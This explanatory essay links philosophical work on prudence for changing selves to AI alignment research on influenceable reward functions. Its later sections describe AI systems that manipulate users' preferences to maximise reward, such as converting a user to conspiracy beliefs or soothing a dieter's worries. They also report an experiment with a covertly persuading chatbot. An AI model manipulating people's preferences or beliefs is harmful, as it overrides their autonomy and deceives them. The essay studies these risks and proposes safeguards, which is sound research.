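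The selves' utilities also need a common scale. One method Pettigrew considers, the zero-one rule, gives each self's best outcome a 1 and her worst a 0. If activism and the secure job are the only two outcomes, each scores 1 from one self and 0 from the other, and equal weights produce a tie. The neutral rule's 11 to 9 result came entirely from the assumption that she wants activism at 25 more strongly than she wants the secure job at 45.

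Pettigrew thinks the weights may depend on how closely we identify with our other selves, and this can bring back the instability of the present rule. Suppose she always gives a weight of 0.7 to the self who is choosing and 0.3 to the other. At 25 she favours activism by 6.5 to 3.5, and at 45 she favours the secure job by 5.5 to 4.5. Someone who knew this could charge her to make a commitment and charge her again to get out of it. Pettigrew argues that being open to exploitation doesn't show that a person is irrational. That seems right if her values have really changed, but the method still won't always give her one answer for her whole life.

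### Creating a want in order to satisfy it

In another of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and working as a conservation officer. Conservation would suit her current values, and police work would frustrate her. But if she trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation would suit her current ones. By the diagonal rule, she should join the police, and the gain would come from changing her values to fit the job.

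If satisfaction is what matters, it is hard to see why changing a want should be worse than changing the world to satisfy it. Suppose the activist, now 45, favours her present life to degree 3. She could move to a secure job and favour that life to degree 7, or take a pill that would make her favour her present life to degree 8. Under the diagonal rule, she should take the pill. The rule also implies that she should instead spend the rest of her life in bed if another pill would make her favour that life to degree 9.

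Saying that the object of the want is good, rather than its satisfaction, doesn't help. Bykvist shows that diagonalism is compatible with either view, and both views count a period as good if she favours it while living through it. His switch from wanting to favouring doesn't help either, because the pill would make her really like being in bed.

The same reasoning can count against raising one's standards. Cheragh, also from Pettigrew's book, is considering writing a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will fall short of them, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. If the disappointment would make her life worse than the longing would, then under the diagonal rule she should not write the novel, or should find a way to keep her standards low.

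One response is to exclude wants that are not autonomous. This excludes a want created by a pill that someone slips into a person's drink, but it is less clear whether it excludes one created by a pill she takes knowingly. People often set out to change their tastes. In an example from Pettigrew, Giang values only seriousness but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail will have that effect. Few people would discount his later enjoyment of a joke just because he had set out to acquire the taste for it.

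The difference may be that Giang already wants to change, whereas the activist would be appalled by the thought of a contented life in bed. Bykvist's view of whole lives can take this into account. Suppose that before choosing, the activist rates the life in bed −6 and the secure job 2, and that afterwards she would rate them 9 and 7. If her earlier attitudes count k times as much as her later ones, the life in bed scores 9 − 6k and the job scores 7 + 2k, so the job is better if k is more than a quarter. This does not protect a small child whose parents raise her to want very little, because she has no earlier attitudes to set against the new ones. A theory on which a good life must also be worthwhile in itself would help in her case, and Bykvist has some sympathy for theories of this kind.

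We could instead separate prudence from well-being and say that a person has prudential reason to get what she wants but not to acquire new wants, even if they would make her better off. She would then have no prudential reason to take the pill, while Giang could still have reason to spend time with Gail because he already wants to change. But the depressed artist would have no prudential reason to recover her interest in her work unless she already wanted to.

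## AI systems that learn or change human preferences

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this case to ask which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve. If the developers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it might soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she isn't trying to diet. She would end up content, but the outcome might have horrified her when she made her first request. Anyone who builds a system that can change people's preferences must therefore decide which of those preferences to use when scoring it.

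### A model in which the reward function changes

In machine learning, a reward function is a formula that scores outcomes to represent what a person wants. Developers usually assume it stays fixed. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, the system takes an action at each step that affects the state of the world, and the reward function scores the step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score.

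Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes her beliefs, her moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates a step. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same step can therefore receive several scores, and the model has no rule for choosing which to use.

Let r(θ, t) be the score that someone in state θ would give to what happens at step t. Over n steps, numbered from 0, three possible objectives are:

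- Real-time reward: r(θ₀, 0) + r(θ₁, 1) + … + r(θₙ₋₁, n − 1). The reward function she has at each step scores that step.
- Initial reward: r(θ₀, 0) + r(θ₀, 1) + … + r(θ₀, n − 1). The reward function she starts with scores every step.
- Final reward: r(θₙ, 0) + r(θₙ, 1) + … + r(θₙ, n − 1). The reward function she ends up with scores every step.

Under some simplifying assumptions, developers already use versions of all three. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time roughly follows real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to final reward, because the rater judges an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled her. Learning a user's reward function once and then training a system on it resembles initial reward.

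The paper compares these with five other objectives:

- Natural-shifts reward scores each step by the reward functions she would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing.
- Constrained real-time reward uses real-time scores, but allows only policies that leave her reward function to develop as it would have without the system.
- Myopic reward counts only the current step, scored by her current reward function.
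- Privileged reward scores every step by a single reward function that the designers consider correct.
- ParetoUD allows only policies that every reward function she could come to have rates at least as highly as inaction. Among those, it picks one that no other allowed policy beats on one reward function while at least matching it on the rest.

### Bob and the would-be poet

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. He would score the two actions as follows:

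| Bob's state | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Converted | 100 | −100 |

Over three steps, doing nothing gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing Bob the content every time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he objects only to the first exposure. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0, so real-time reward favours converting him only when there are at least three steps. Final reward favours converting him even when there is only one step, because he is a believer by the end of it and scores it 100.

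Under initial reward, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state, because in that state he would score three exposures at −300. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his reward function, it favours keeping him a believer and converting him again if he ever changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Their other main example, adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing the ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. He would dislike being a poet once he became one. Initial reward favours encouraging him to become a poet and to remain one, although he would then score every step at −10. Those scores don't count under initial reward, so the result would be the same if he were far more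 miserable. Real-time reward favours leaving him alone.

A third case has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she is energised she will want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no objective that depends only on the numbers can do both. One could object that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases, such as the fact that conspiracy content misleads people. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is partly true, but think it would be very hard in practice to get all the relevant information from people and express it as rewards.

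### Longer and shorter horizons

Converting Bob becomes worthwhile only from the third step, but the paper proves a more general result. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states, the outcome of every action is certain, and the person has exactly two possible reward functions. She starts with one and can switch to the other only through a particular action, which the system can reach and she can't reverse. Suppose the system could earn a higher long-run average real-time reward per step after changing her than it ever could without changing her. Then, over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her.

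This is because the loss from bringing about the change is fixed, while the gain grows with every step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he reverts when the system stops. But the same reasoning applies, since converted Bob provides 100 per step, compared with 10 for natural Bob.

Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably prevent unwanted influence. In another of the paper's examples, a user at first gets more out of a clickbait item than an ordinary news story, but then loses trust in the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait because it doesn't account for the later loss of trust.

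### Where the eight objectives fail

Here is what each objective recommends for Bob, starting in his natural state, and for Derek, starting with his ambition:

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage poetry until the last step |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
| Natural-shifts | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
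| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen reward function | Depends on the chosen reward function |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage unwanted influence or are too cautious. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harming Bob and Derek only by doing nothing, and they would also leave Diana on the couch. ParetoUD does allow some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck would be the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

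The authors say their judgements about which influence is undesirable are open to dispute. Their invented examples show that each objective can go wrong, but not how often it would in a real product.

### Comparison with Bykvist's rule

Carroll and colleagues cite "Prudence for Changing Selves" in an appendix. They read Bykvist as saying that we should consider how the people we could become would evaluate the worlds they are in. They object that this means trusting the judgement of future selves, which is questionable if something has unduly influenced those selves. They describe the article as about decisions over time, although its main subject is conflict between possible selves.

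The authors compare initial reward to Parfit's present-aim theory and connect privileged reward with theories that appeal to an ideal observer or to what people would want if they knew more. They don't compare real-time reward with the time-bound rule or the diagonal rule, so those comparisons are an interpretation of their work.

Real-time reward, like the time-bound rule, evaluates what happens at a time by the attitudes the person has then. Both can therefore recommend creating a want that is easy to satisfy.

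Initial reward resembles deferring to present wants only for a single decision. Someone who follows her present wants will consult them again at the next decision, when they may have changed. If the system followed Derek's present wants, it would encourage him while he was ambitious and stop once he was unhappy, whereas under initial reward it would never stop encouraging him.

Privileged reward resembles relying on idealised wants, and it leaves designers with the problem of saying what those wants are.

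Bykvist uses a person's laundered attitudes toward whole lives, while these objectives (apart from myopic reward) add up scores for separate steps. The scores also aren't laundered. Carroll and colleagues define a reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person in her current state, and they expect it to reflect her biases and passing moods.

We could still put Bob into an attitude grid by treating each self's total for the three steps as his attitude to the whole life. The first column is the life without conspiracy content, and the second is the life with it. The rows are (30, −300) for natural Bob and (−300, 300) for converted Bob. The diagonal rule favours conversion by 300 to 30, a wider margin than real-time reward gives, because the diagonal rule doesn't count Bob's objection to the first exposure.

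Bykvist could reply that laundering would remove converted Bob's attitude. But a conspiracy theorist's preferences can be coherent, and so rational in Bykvist's sense. Laundering would probably have to exclude the attitude as non-autonomous instead, and the diagonal rule has no test for which kinds of influence make an attitude non-autonomous.

The paper also has an example in which maximizing real-time reward goes against the preferences of both selves. The person scores inaction at 5 and an influencing action at 0. If the system influences her, she will score them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but three steps of inaction earn 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

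In a grid with one row for each self, and columns for the life without influence and the life with it, the rows are (15, 5) and (75, 65). Both selves prefer the life without influence, but the diagonal rule ranks the life with influence higher, by 65 to 15. Bykvist accepts verdicts like this because he rejects Dominance. Carroll and colleagues treat the example as an objection to real-time reward, because they think the system should respect a judgement on which all her selves agree.

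These positions are compatible, because Bykvist's rule is about what is good for a person, not what others are allowed to do to her. Even if you would be better off married, your friends have no right to trick you into it. Similarly, a company might have no right to convert Bob even if he would be better off as a believer. The designer of an AI system has to decide in advance what the system may do to people, because it will do whatever scores highest on its objective.

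### Learning how another self would feel

Suppose a single woman is wondering whether to marry, and her AI assistant has years of data about her. At best, the assistant can use the data to fill in the single self's row of the grid, say 8 for marriage and 6 for single life. To apply the diagonal rule, it also needs the score she would give marriage once she was married. If that score is −2, she should stay single, and if it is 9, she should marry. Her past behavior need not reveal the score, because she has never been the married self who would give it.

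Carroll and colleagues describe a similar limit on learning from feedback. If people evaluate what is happening to them only in their current state, the system never learns how they would evaluate it in a different one. It might learn just one number in the grid, her attitude to the life she is leading.

One proposal is to learn the missing reward functions from other people. Developers would group people by cognitive state, learn a reward function for each group, and use people's histories to learn how they move between states. For the woman considering marriage, this means finding married people who used to be like her and asking how they feel about being married. The method works only if different people can share a cognitive state, if the same events would change them in the same way, and if developers can tell which state each person is in. People who chose to marry may also have differed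 all along from those who didn't.

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two answers is better. The usual statistical model of these choices, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. So even with unlimited comparisons from every possible self, developers wouldn't know whether the married self liked being married. They would have to ask people how much they liked their own lives and, in some cases, put the responses on a common scale.

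### How much AI systems change attitudes

Bob changes his mind after one exposure, but real people are usually harder to influence. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an unmodified version, and some of that group then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

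The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, but this explains only part of the difference, since the estimated effect on those who did receive a covert argument was still just 0.068.

The provider doesn't seem to have gained from covert persuasion. Participants in that group sent about as many messages as the others, but were less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by 0.113 standard deviations on each measure. However, the experiment doesn't test the incentive in the theorem, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people and didn't train it to maximise their satisfaction. A system trained to please its users might be more likely to agree with them than to argue.

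Chatbots can also change people's views without being told to persuade them. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned most of them to discuss policy proposals with one of six AI models, while a control group talked about travel. The study covered 65 proposals. People's answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for US political issues, and by 1.30 points for rules for AI chatbots. Some of that movement is probably noise, since people rarely answer a question exactly the same way twice, but the discussions did shift views relative to the control group.

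In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with an AI system about feminism. Even the version that was assigned no position made participants' opinions more favourable to feminism. An objective that penalises only deliberate persuasion would not cover this kind of influence.

All three studies measured opinions on public questions. Bykvist's theory is about how people feel about their own lives, and laundering might exclude many of the opinions the studies measured.

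### Telling legitimate influence from illegitimate influence

Hewitt and colleagues propose judging an AI system's influence by comparing it with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers measure the views of a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. This standard is appealing because people can agree that the process is fair without agreeing on which way opinions should move.

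Across the 65 proposals, opinions tended to change in the same direction after conversations with AI as they had in earlier polls. But unlike the polls, the AI conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The authors warn that similar results don't prove that people changed their minds for similar reasons, and that an AI system might sometimes inform people better than a poll would. The standard would also be difficult to apply to private decisions, because we can't learn from a poll whether Derek should become a poet.

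*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of influence instead, by capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences in any single step and in total over a given period. This would prevent a sudden conversion like Bob's, or a series of small changes that added up to one. But a limit on size alone doesn't distinguish a change the person wants from one she would hate. The proposal allows the standard to vary with context, so that a teaching system, for example, could be compared with a human tutor.

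Other tests depend on the person's own judgment. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Bob would approve of his conversion once converted, so it passes this test. Pettigrew's stricter test requires her to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after, and ParetoUD extends this requirement to a whole series of actions. The requirement protects Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana if she objects while tired.

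The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. Consent could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if she had told the trainer in advance to ignore her when she was tired. But Alice gave her assistant a similar instruction and later withdrew it, so a designer who relies on consent still has to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice can give it.
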